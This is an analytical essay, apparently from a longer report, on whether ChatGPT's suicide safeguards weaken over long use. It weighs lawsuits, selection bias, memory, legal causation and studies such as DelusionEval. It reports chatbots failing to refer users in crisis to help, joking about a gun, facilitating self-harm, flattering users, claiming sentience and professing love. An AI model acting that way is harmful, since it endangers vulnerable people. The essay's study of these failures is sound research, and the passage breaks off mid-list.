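Memory, rather than session length, could explain the failures. But memory is also one way that span of use could affect replies, so evidence that memory made replies worse would support an effect of span.

A change to ChatGPT's memory on April 10, 2025 made the two harder to separate. ChatGPT already carried over saved details, and after the change it could also draw on a paid user's whole chat history. The programmer Simon Willison dates the change to the same day and notes that ChatGPT now behaves as if it recalls earlier conversations (Willison, 2025). Opening a new chat still cleared the current text, but it no longer gave these users a fresh start.

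OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Shamblin's lawyers claim that memory helped ChatGPT appear to understand him better than any human could, and also that ChatGPT ignored the distress he had already revealed. Both claims could be true despite the apparent conflict. When OpenAI introduced memory, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from storing sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Memory could then keep a nickname and a friendly tone but leave out the warning signs. The steering did not always work, since one of Irwin's saved memories recorded his depression.

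ChatGPT's Temporary Chat feature does not use memory. Someone with a long chat history could therefore easily compare replies with and without memory by sending the same message many times in ordinary new chats and in temporary ones.

The staggered release offers another test. Between April 10 and June 3, Plus and Pro users had the broader memory and free users did not, but both groups could get the same updates to GPT-4o. If memory was harmful, replies to paying users with long histories should have worsened more over those weeks than replies to free users with similar histories. OpenAI may have the data to check this, but the plaintiffs' logs are too few to do so.

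### Why one person's history cannot separate the explanations

Over months of use, a person's message history grows, the chatbot's memory has more to draw on, and the model may be updated. In these cases, the user was often also becoming more unwell and asking more dangerous questions. Because these changes overlap, a reader can't tell from one log how the model Adam Raine used in December would have answered him in April, or how the April model would have answered him after only a week of use.

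Suppose a chatbot responds badly to 10 percent of disclosures before an update and 40 percent afterwards, and the length of the conversation has no effect. Someone who makes 50 disclosures before the update and 50 after it will receive about 5 bad responses in the first half of the log and 20 in the second, so the safeguard will seem to have worn down as the conversation went on. Someone who starts on the day of the update will see a rate of about 40 percent from the beginning, which would show that the update was the cause.

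The detailed ChatGPT complaints include no such new user. Shamblin, Carrier, Brooks, Irwin and Lines all started using ChatGPT in 2023, and their crises all came between March and July 2025, so long use and recent versions of GPT-4o coincide across these users as well as within each log. Raine, the exception, started about a year later and reached a crisis in the same months after much shorter use, which fits a change in the product better than a fixed amount of use. But he was also younger than the others and had a history of suicidal thoughts, so his case can't establish which explanation is right.

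### How many separate confirmations the cases provide

Some of the same lawyers also worked on several of the complaints. Tech Justice Law Project prepared the original *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* with the firm Edelson, which now represents the Raines on its own. Lawyers from Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center write that Raine "built in large part" on their earlier work against Character.AI, in the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order. The two organisations also filed the seven suits of November 2025, one of them with a third firm.

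Shared drafting explains some of the matching language in the complaints. Shamblin, Brooks and *Irwin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025) all describe the tragedy as "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices, and Raine contains almost the same sentence. The complaints name the plaintiffs' lawyers, although TechRepublic's *More Families Take OpenAI to Court Over Alleged ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2025), which also noted the repetition, reported that the plaintiffs had filed without lawyers.

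Some of the shared language describes change over time. Headings in the Raine complaint present ChatGPT as going from "Homework Helper" to "Confidant" and then "Suicide Coach". Shamblin's lawyers describe a similar progression and also use "Suicide Coach". Their account may have taken its outline from the Raine complaint, so the similarity doesn't establish that two families independently noticed the same decline. Evidence of whether ChatGPT's behaviour followed that outline has to come from the dated messages.

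The copying may have duplicated evidence in at least one place. Both complaints quote ChatGPT promising to be there with the "same voice, same stillness, always ready". The quote appears in nearly identical paragraphs about GPT-4o's design and does not resemble the slang ChatGPT used with Shamblin. It probably came from Raine's log, or from another source the lawyers used for both complaints, so it should count as one piece of evidence unless Shamblin's log also contains it.

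Later suits follow the same pattern. *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) list lawyers from the same two organisations and also concern GPT-4o. In *Winters v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Tech Justice Law sues ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors, as the Raines' lawyers did. Bernard and Hendrix's account suggests that only two groups of lawyers were behind the twelve complaints that states and Tech Justice Law's clients filed on October 14, 2026.

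Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. They estimate how many independent interviews the answers are worth with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cases, and ρ (rho) measures how similar they are because of their common source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. No one knows the value of ρ for these lawsuits. If it were 0.2, ten complaints would count as about 3.6 independent ones, and the 33 suits in the coordinated group as about 4.5. Adding more suits of the same kind could never bring the equivalent number of independent suits above 5.

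The cases also share a model, GPT-4o, so even ten accurate logs showing its safeguards weakening would establish a fault in GPT-4o, not in chatbots generally. Independent evidence would have to come from other models and from people who did not choose the cases or the excerpts. A different law firm, Hagens Berman, represents Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, but that suit also concerns GPT-4o.

The chat logs can be accurate even though the complaints share wording. Lawyers who sue over one product for many clients have good reason to reuse their account of the company, its launch of GPT-4o and the legal claims, because those parts would be the same for every client. The conversations themselves differ in ways a template would not produce. For example, ChatGPT titled one set of Alice Carrier's chats "Trying Again Together" and Shamblin's last conversation "Casual Conversation".

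## Selection and missing denominators

Even complete and accurate logs from every plaintiff would leave out people who never sued. To estimate how often a safeguard fails, researchers must divide the number of failures by a denominator, such as the total number of times users disclosed suicidal thoughts. To test whether failures become more common as a user's history gets longer, they need both numbers for early disclosures and for late ones. The lawsuits document only some of the failures and don't provide the denominators.

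### From a conversation to a lawsuit

A bad reply normally reaches a court only if serious harm follows, the log survives and someone finds it, the user or their family is willing to sue, and a lawyer takes the case. Each of these conditions is probably easier to meet when the chat history is long and dramatic.

People whose distress lasts for months have more time to write to a chatbot about it, and they are at greater risk of serious harm. Heavy use and injury would therefore often occur together even if the chatbot had contributed nothing. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), Meetali Jain, the founder of Tech Justice Law, describes people who used chatbots for up to 10, 12 or 16 hours a day at the peak of a delusion or obsession. They are people who asked a lawyer for help, and roughly 80 percent of them are men. The article's summary concludes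 that chatbot addiction is "especially prevalent among boys and men". That may be true, but the 80 percent figure could also arise if men were more likely to contact her organisation.

A chat log can lead to a lawsuit only if someone reads it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody had seen those messages, her death would have had no visible connection to ChatGPT. ABA Journal reports that Megan Garcia discovered her son's relationship with the Daenerys character only after he died. A relative who opens an account will notice months of despair, but a single terrible exchange among hundreds of chats about homework is easier to miss and easier for the user to delete.

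The next filter is the decision to sue, which can mean making a dead child's most private messages public. Garcia is a lawyer, so she knew more than most parents about what a lawsuit involves. A long record may also make a family more willing to sue, because they can see a relationship developing in it, while a single bad reply looks more like a glitch. The cases can't confirm this because they don't include families who decided against suing.

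Lawyers then choose among the people who come to them. Many injury lawyers work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the money if they win and nothing if they lose, so they have good reason to turn down weak cases. Herbert Kritzer surveyed about 500 such lawyers in Wisconsin and found that they accepted an average of 46 percent of potential clients, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Think you know lawyers* (1997). Lawyers may accept a smaller share of potential clients in chatbot cases. Jain estimates that around 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024. Even if it had filed all 33 suits in the coordinated group against OpenAI, which it did not, that would be only about one suit for every eight people.

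Some law firms publish their criteria for choosing clients. Morgan & Morgan's *AI Chatbot Suicide & Self-Harm Lawsuit* lists cases in which a child under 18 "regularly" used a chatbot and then died by suicide, attempted suicide or self-harmed. Levin Law's *AI Suicide Lawsuits* lists "extensive use" as its first criterion. If all of these firms' clients turned out to be regular or extensive users, that would show only that the firms had followed their criteria.

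Lawyers also have a legal reason to prefer clients with long chat records, because one theory of harm requires them. PBG Law's *AI Chatbot Injury and Wrongful Death Lawyers* describes a feedback loop in which a vulnerable person relies more and more on a chatbot that keeps validating them. The firm adds that a reply that looks harmless alone may mean something different after thousands of messages.

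Criteria for accepting cases vary between law firms. Wisner Baum's *AI Chatbot Injury & Wrongful Death Lawsuits* sets no minimum amount of use and accepts claims of worsening depression or lost sleep, even without a death or hospital stay. It also tells potential clients to export their chat history first, which helps preserve shorter records. A case with a short history can be selected if it is vivid enough. The firm describes a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died less than two months after he began using Google's Gemini. The father alleges that Gemini professed love for his son and sent him on a series of "missions".

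Medical malpractice research shows how poorly lawsuits can represent the failures behind them. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) estimated that negligence had injured 27,179 patients in New York State, 7.6 times the number of malpractice claims (3,570). Fewer than half of those claims concerned injuries that the researchers classed as negligent, so under 7 percent of the negligent injuries led to a claim. Nobody has made a similar comparison for chatbots. The percentages could be very different, but there is no obvious reason to expect chatbot lawsuits to be more representative.

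Modest differences in selection at each stage can multiply into a large one. Suppose a heavy user who receives a bad reply is twice as likely as a light user to get through each of the four filters. The heavy user is then 16 times (2⁴) as likely to end up in court, even if both received identical replies.

### A constant failure rate

Heavy users also receive more bad replies because they send more messages. Suppose every disclosure of risk has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad response. The chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.999ⁿ for *n* disclosures) is then 1.0 percent for a user who makes 10 disclosures and 63 percent for a user who makes 1,000.

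Whether heavy users also make up most of the people affected depends on how many heavy users there are. If 100,000 light users make 10 disclosures each and 1,000 heavy users make 1,000 each, each group makes a million disclosures. At a rate of one bad response per 1,000 disclosures, each group receives about 1,000 bad responses. These reach about 996 light users but only 632 heavy users, because heavy users more often receive several, so light users are still the majority of those affected.

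The filters reverse this. If 1 in 500 affected light users sues, and affected heavy users are 16 times as likely to sue, light users file about 2 lawsuits and heavy users file about 20. Someone reading the 22 complaints would see that about nine out of ten plaintiffs had used the chatbot intensively for months before it failed them, and might reasonably suspect that months of use had weakened the safeguard.

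### A rising failure rate

Now suppose the safeguard does weaken. The chance of a bad response is 1 in 2,000 for each of a user's first 500 disclosures and 3 in 2,000 for each of the next 500. Everything else stays the same.

| | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad response, disclosures 1–500 | 0.05% × 2 = 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Chance of a bad response, disclosures 501–1,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |
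| Light users with at least one bad response | 996 | 499 |
| Heavy users with at least one bad response | 632 | 632 |
| Lawsuits from light users | 2 | 1 |
| Lawsuits from heavy users | 20 | 20 |

The rising failure rate produces 21 lawsuits instead of 22, and 20 of them still come from heavy users. No one could tell from these lawsuits whether the failure rate had tripled or stayed the same.

Complete logs would help distinguish the two rates, because half of the heavy users' bad responses fall among their first 500 disclosures under the constant rate, but only a quarter do under the rising rate. However, a death distorts this evidence too. If a user dies soon after a bad response, that response appears near the end of the log whether or not the safeguard had weakened. The user also survived whatever the chatbot wrote earlier. Someone who died after a bad response on the first day would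 leave a short log, and short logs are the least likely to reach a court.

Cumulative exposure alone probably can't explain the bad responses Adam Raine received from ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If each had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad response, he would have had a 31 percent chance of receiving at least one. His parents quote around ten. The probability of ten or more at that rate is far below one in a billion, so a log like his would be very unlikely to occur even once among all of ChatGPT's users if failures were rare and random, and something made bad responses much more common in his conversations.

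Something other than the length of the conversations may have caused the high rate of bad replies. The rate may have been high for everyone who raised the same subjects with the same version of GPT-4o. It may instead have been high for Raine in particular because of how he worded his messages, or one bad reply may have made the next more likely. Lawsuits would tend to select users with high rates, since someone who receives ten bad replies has a far stronger case than someone who receives one.

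### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known population figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, which estimated that around 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman had put weekly users at 800 million that month, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages show signs of possible psychosis or mania.

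OpenAI calls these numbers its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of distress and uses a detection system to find conversations that match. Rare conditions are hard to count this way because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. When real cases are very rare, even a few false alarms per thousand users can distort the total.

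Suppose that 0.10 percent of users really show signs of suicidal planning, and that the system finds 80 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else, it will report 0.15 percent, and nearly half of the people it counts will be false alarms. OpenAI does not state whether it corrects its estimate for such errors. The system may also be more likely to count heavy users, because someone who sends 500 messages a week gives it a hundred times as many chances to flag something as someone who sends five.

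OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, did not revise the 0.15 percent figure. It reported more than 900 million weekly users, so if the share had not changed, it would represent about 1.35 million people a week. It also said that the lawsuits involve many circumstances "often not reflected in the initial filings". This is a fair warning that filings can be selective about the facts of a case, though it comes from the defendant.

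The 0.15 percent figure covers people who disclosed a risk, including those whom ChatGPT answered well. Wisner Baum lists the resulting figure of over a million people a week as evidence that the chatbot mental health crisis is "not hypothetical". It is good evidence that many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed them.

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* takes a failure rate from the same report, stating that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time. That figure appears to come from the test of deliberately difficult conversations in which GPT-5 scored 91 percent, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Multiplying it by 1.2 million people would give 108,000 failures a week, a number with no basis. The test also graded replies against OpenAI's whole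 standard for such conversations, and referring people to professional help is only one part of that standard.

OpenAI seems to have a failure rate for real conversations, but it published only how much that rate fell. It estimates that its recent changes cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it would need the rates before and after the changes to calculate. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 10 to 3.5 percent or from 0.1 to 0.035 percent, and the number of people affected would differ a hundredfold.

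Even the missing rate would be an overall average. To look for a length effect, OpenAI would have to group disclosures by how much interaction came before them and report a rate for each group, preferably for one model version at a time. The data would have to include people who were never injured and never complained.

### How unusual heavy use is

A year later OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours straight. Adam Raine's parents say he was using it for 3.7 hours a day in March 2025, roughly 15 times that average.

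These figures help show how atypical the plaintiffs are, but a small share of users can still be a large number of people. If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, 1 percent would be 100,000. The figures don't count safeguard failures, so they don't show whether a disclosure is more dangerous in a long session than in a short one. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Without knowing how many similar conversations end within five minutes anyway, it is hard to tell whether the reminder had an effect.

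On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI had introduced in August. Its testers used more than a dozen accounts and found that the chatbot did not reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help. It also often alerted parents late or not at all when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Geo News reports that parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI disputes the results and says much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked to a parent's long enough for the controls to be active.

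If the testers are right, this safeguard worked worse for new users than for longer-term users, the opposite of what the lawsuits suggest. Lawsuits would be a poor way to discover this, because if a child had used the chatbot for only three days, the family would be less likely to find the messages, and a law firm looking for extensive use would be less likely to take the case.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

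ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide soon after using it, even if it has no influence on them. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 900 million weekly users would have about 81,000 suicides a year, or more than 1,500 a week. The true number could be higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health.

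Not all of these people would have mentioned their distress to the chatbot. If only 1 in 100 had, there would still be about 800 deaths a year in which relatives could find messages about suicide in the person's account, many times the number of lawsuits. Several dozen such cases therefore can't establish that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. A comparison with the general population wouldn't either, because people who tell a chatbot that they are planning to die are at much higher risk than average before it replies.

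A death can follow a chatbot conversation by coincidence, but coincidence can't explain what the chatbot wrote. Even if Zane Shamblin would have died without ChatGPT, its jokes about his gun were a failed crisis response. To find out whether ChatGPT affects the number of deaths, researchers would also have to count people who called a hotline because ChatGPT told them to, and those people have no reason to sue.

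### What one documented failure can establish

Selection affects how common a failure seems, but not whether it happened. If the log of Shamblin's last night is authentic, he told ChatGPT about a goodbye note and a gun, and it did not mention a hotline for hours.

One authentic case is also enough to refute a claim that something never happens. After that night, a company could not maintain that ChatGPT always refers users to help when they announce a plan. A single case is less able to refute the claim that safeguards do not weaken as conversations get longer, because that claim concerns a rate, and a stable safeguard can seem to weaken in one log by chance.

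Even a low, constant failure rate would hardly be reassuring. If 1.35 million people each made one disclosure a week and 1 in 1,000 responses were bad, about 1,350 people would receive a bad response every week.

### How drug regulators treat case reports

Drug regulators routinely deal with a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports from doctors, patients and drug companies of suspected side effects. The reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, many side effects go unreported, and some of the reported illnesses would have occurred anyway. The FDA therefore warns against using the reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. It treats an unusual pattern as a *signal*, a possible link that deserves investigation.

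One way to find a signal is to use the other reports as a substitute for the missing denominator. Analysts compare the share of reports about one drug that mention a given illness with the share for all other drugs:

proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the illness, and *b* is the number that don't. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If 25 of 500 reports about a new drug mention liver injury, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5 percent divided by 1 percent, or 5. A common rule of thumb requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test result showing that chance is an unlikely explanation.

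Reviewers then read the individual cases to check whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, whether it went away when the patient stopped, whether it returned if the patient started again, and what else could have caused it. A regulator can issue a warning or suspend a product at this stage, while researchers carry out a study with proper denominators.

Such studies sometimes confirm the signal. In July 1999, US health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine for infants after 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage. The manufacturer withdrew it that October, and controlled studies later put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Waiting for those studies would have exposed many more children to that risk. In other cases, the studies do not support the signal. After the blood thinner dabigatran came on the market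 in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The FDA then examined insurance and medical records and found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug. Doctors already expected bleeding from warfarin, so they may have been less inclined to report it.

Publicity can inflate the number of chatbot lawsuits in the same way. Other families learn from news of the first cases that a lawsuit is possible, and law firms advertise for more clients. The growth of the coordinated group from 12 suits in February 2026 to 33 in December is therefore weak evidence that the harm was increasing.

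By a regulator's standards, the lawsuits are a strong signal that ChatGPT has given dangerous replies to people in crisis, because the logs record those replies. They are a much weaker signal that long conversations make such replies more likely. A drug-safety database would have the same weakness if doctors reported liver injuries mainly in patients who had taken a drug for months. The drug would seem to cause harm slowly even if it was most dangerous in the first week. A regulator could still act on such a signal by asking the manufacturer for better data, and in OpenAI's case could start with the failure rates behind its 65 percent reduction.

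## What courts ask for and what better studies would measure

A regulator can act on a signal, but a plaintiff has to prove that a product caused a particular injury. Lawyers usually divide that proof into *general causation*, whether the product can cause this kind of harm at all, and *specific causation*, whether it did so in the plaintiff's case. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) explains both terms for judges. It is a chapter in the current *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published jointly by the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

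In the Raine case, the general question is whether a chatbot's replies can make a suicide more likely. The specific question is whether Adam Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had answered him differently. The families have to prove that the bad replies caused harm. A length effect is a possible explanation for why ChatGPT gave those replies, which neither question addresses.

### California's substantial-factor test

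California jurors learn the test for causation from a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). The defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases, conduct fails the test if the same harm would have occurred without it. The plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not.

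A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), adds that a defendant can't escape responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in the harm. The council wrote the instruction for negligence claims and tells courts to adapt it for product liability. Under this rule, Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would help OpenAI if they showed that he would have died anyway, but not if they were only one cause among several.

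A plaintiff can therefore prove causation without proving that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. If a jury finds that Zane Shamblin would probably have lived had ChatGPT directed him to emergency help when he mentioned a gun, causation doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT would also have joked about a gun with a new user.

Conversation length would matter more if a plaintiff argued that the product was defective because it didn't limit long sessions. The plaintiff would then have to show that a limit would probably have prevented the harm. Even so, these complaints allege several defects, and a jury may not explain which one it accepted.

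### Case reports and expert witnesses

California requires expert testimony when causation is too complex for common experience. Medical experts often use what lawyers call *differential etiology*, in which they list every scientifically plausible cause of the injury, then eliminate the less likely ones until the most likely remains. Wong and colleagues cite federal rulings that an expert need not exclude every alternative, but must explain why a likely cause raised by the defence was not responsible. An expert for the Raines would have to address Adam's history in this way.

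ChatGPT can be on the list of plausible causes only if there is evidence of general causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in the manual's previous edition, treats general causation as a question for epidemiology, which compares the risk of harm between groups of people. The lawsuits are closer to case reports, which Wong and colleagues place at the bottom of the medical evidence hierarchy, below observational studies and randomised trials.

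Like drug regulators, they still value case reports as possible first signals of a danger, which later research may or may not confirm. Collecting more reports does not by itself solve the problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm, 102 of which involve delusions, but a collection of harmed users includes no comparable group of unharmed users.

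The California Supreme Court (2012) set out the state's standard for expert opinions in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, blamed the university for a failed clinical study. Its expert predicted that, without the failure, the company would have become a world leader in its industry. The trial judge excluded this testimony as speculation. In reviewing that decision, the Supreme Court described three grounds for keeping an expert's opinion from the jury:

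- the expert relied on a type of material that experts can't reasonably rely on
- the material doesn't support the expert's reasons
- the opinion is speculative

Suppose an expert testified that long conversations weaken ChatGPT's safeguards, and relied only on other plaintiffs' complaints. The defence could argue that there was "too great an analytical gap" between the evidence and the opinion, a phrase the court took from a federal case. That objection would be strong for the reasons given in the previous section. But the court also warned judges not to choose between competing experts or settle scientific disputes, so a well-designed study could reach the jury even if other researchers disagreed with its conclusions.

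New methods may face a further obstacle in California. Faigman and Imwinkelried (2013) write in *Wading Into the Daubert Tide* that the state's approach may prove more demanding than the federal one, because California seems to have also kept an older test that requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted among scientists. Lawyers could argue about whether that test applies to software that scores thousands of chatbot replies.

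### What discovery could add

OpenAI's records could fill many of the gaps in the complaints.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every message, with its time and a conversation number | How much interaction came before each reply, within the session and overall |
| The model version and hidden instructions behind each reply | Whether a change followed an update |
| The memories supplied to the model | What carried over from earlier conversations |
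| Moderation scores and any switch to another model | Whether a safeguard outside the model missed the danger, or detected it and did nothing |
| Internal test results by message number | Whether safety fell during conversations under controlled conditions |

The internal tests would be especially useful because they don't depend on which users were harmed. They could also show results by stage of conversation, which OpenAI's published averages don't.

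In the newspapers' copyright case, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the news organisations' work and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Measuring how often chatbots fail in a crisis would require a complete sample, because a search for the worst responses would find failures without showing how many conversations they came from.

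It is unclear whether the 20 million logs are a random sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court considered the reduction from tens of billions of logs as a privacy protection, but the logs could have been chosen at random or by some other rule. If OpenAI took all 20 million from one month, for example, they would provide little evidence about other versions of its models.

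A random sample of this size could show whether ChatGPT's safeguards fail more often late in long conversations. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Even if each log held only one message from a user, 20 million logs would contain about 10,000 such messages, and complete conversations would contain more. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 came after the hundredth message of a conversation. If ChatGPT failed in 15 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

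Such a sample would still have limits. If it consisted of separate conversations with the names removed, researchers could study session length but not how long each person had used the chatbot, because they couldn't connect one person's chats. People who disclose suicidal thoughts after 100 messages may also differ from those who do so right away. The protective order governs how the parties may use the logs, so the families' lawyers can't use them freely. The lawyers could ask for their own sample, with additional long conversations and a code linking each user's chats.

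### Comparing early and late replies in one log

A researcher with one person's complete log could look for a length effect by comparing that person's early and late disclosures. This avoids comparing heavy users with light users, who may differ in many ways.

1. Two coders read the user's messages without seeing the chatbot's replies and mark every disclosure of risk.
2. They rate how severe and how explicit each disclosure is. The researcher records the model version, the number of earlier messages in the conversation and the number of days since the person first used the chatbot.
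3. Different raters score the replies in random order, with the dates removed, using one fixed standard.
4. The researcher pairs early disclosures with late ones of the same severity, wording and model version, and compares the scores.

Suppose this produces 60 pairs. In 40 of them, both replies pass or both fail. In 14, only the late reply fails, and in 6, only the early one does. The failure rate has risen by

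(14 − 6) ÷ 60 ≈ 13 percentage points

If length made no difference, each of the 20 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and chance would produce 14 or more late failures about 6 percent of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that length matters. If a second person's log gave the same numbers, the probability of a combined result at least this lopsided would fall to about 1 percent. The study would therefore need logs from many people, including some who came to no harm.

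Blind scoring matters because a rater who knows that a reply came an hour before a death will probably judge it more harshly. Courts don't always require it. Wong and colleagues describe a lawsuit over cervical smear slides in which the appeals court did not require the blind review that professional guidelines called for. The court noted that the groups behind the guidelines had an interest in making their members harder to sue.

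Removing the dates won't always hide when a reply was written, since a late reply may use a nickname or mention something from months before. Raters could be shown less of the conversation, but then they could miss replies that are bad only because of what the user disclosed earlier. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) offers a partial solution. Its automated judge scored each reply to a simulated user with a description of the user's situation in place of the conversation history. But that description included the expected outcome, which a blind rater shouldn't know. Scoring every reply twice, with and without the history, would show whether seeing the history changes the result.

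Even a careful study of this kind can't fully rule out the rival explanations. A person may be much more unwell when sending the second of two messages with the same severity rating, and OpenAI may have adjusted the model without renaming it. The user may also have learned which phrases get an answer, and a late message usually follows more talk about death than an early one.

### What 19 people's logs show

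The most detailed study of real logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), covers far more messages than any lawsuit. Its 391,562 messages come from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The Stanford-led team developed 28 labels for behaviour by users and chatbots, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to apply them to every message. On a test sample, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9 percent of the time.

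The researchers checked the most sensitive labels by hand, and two of them confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the model had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent, or about seven cases. These figures support the families' general claim that chatbots handle such disclosures inconsistently, but they don't show whether the responses got worse over time. People averaged fewer than four confirmed disclosures each, which would give too few pairs for the comparison described above.

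The study did find that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers suggest that safeguards on these subjects may degrade over many messages. But the analysis used the content of a message to predict how much conversation would follow it, so the romance may have lengthened the conversations rather than resulted from their length.

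Like the lawsuits, this study draws on a selected group of cases. Some participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues therefore ask companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including worrying patterns of use that did not lead to reported harm. Those cases would give researchers some of the comparisons they now lack.

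The logs also show that heavy use does not always mean long conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82 (391,562 messages ÷ 4,761 conversations), so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the message total.

### Tests that control the conversation

In an experiment, the tester decides what comes before a disclosure. The simplest version is the replay proposed earlier for Shamblin's and Brooks's conversations, in which the tester sends the same message after a short history and after a long one. Because the message is identical, the user's condition can't affect the difference between the chatbot's replies.

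Many tests with several messages change more than the length of the conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models became less safe as a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal. The paper doesn't attribute this to length alone, because the user's repeated attempts and the model's earlier answers accumulated along with the number of messages.

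*TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-message conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4 percent after the first message to 63.0 percent after the second, then fell to 53.1 percent after the third. The conversations involved medical questions rather than crises, but the sharp early rise resembles the exchange in which ChatGPT dropped a refusal after a single follow-up from Adam Raine. Neither failure required a long conversation, and the drop after the third message doesn't fit a safeguard that steadily weakens.

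*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varied conversation length and found that it affected the accuracy of answers to yes-or-no questions. It is uncertain how far this applies to crisis responses, since a model can lose track of facts without becoming more willing to discuss suicide.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the closest test to the lawsuits, uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's real chatbot logs. Each tested model received the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. When the test moved on to the user's next message, the history contained the original chatbot's reply instead of the tested model's. Another model judged the results.

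To study length, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversations and tested GPT-5.4 again. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent. This is the best available evidence that length affects crisis responses. A separate analysis controlled for how often the earlier replies had already shown the behaviour in question. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, by about 4 percentage points, and the rate of expressions of closeness, such as romantic interest in the user, by about 6 points. The rate of discouraging harm fell by about 4 points.

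The effects on flattery and on facilitating harm were too small to distinguish from zero. The result for facilitating harm offers limited reassurance, because GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm in the short excerpts and the test used only a few people's conversations. The lawsuits allege both that chatbots failed to urge people toward safety and that they helped with suicides. Still, the result suggests that the first failure can become more likely in a model without the second becoming more likely too.

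There are several reasons for caution about the rise from 30.0 to 41.1 percent:

- It rests on 40 excerpts from only six people.
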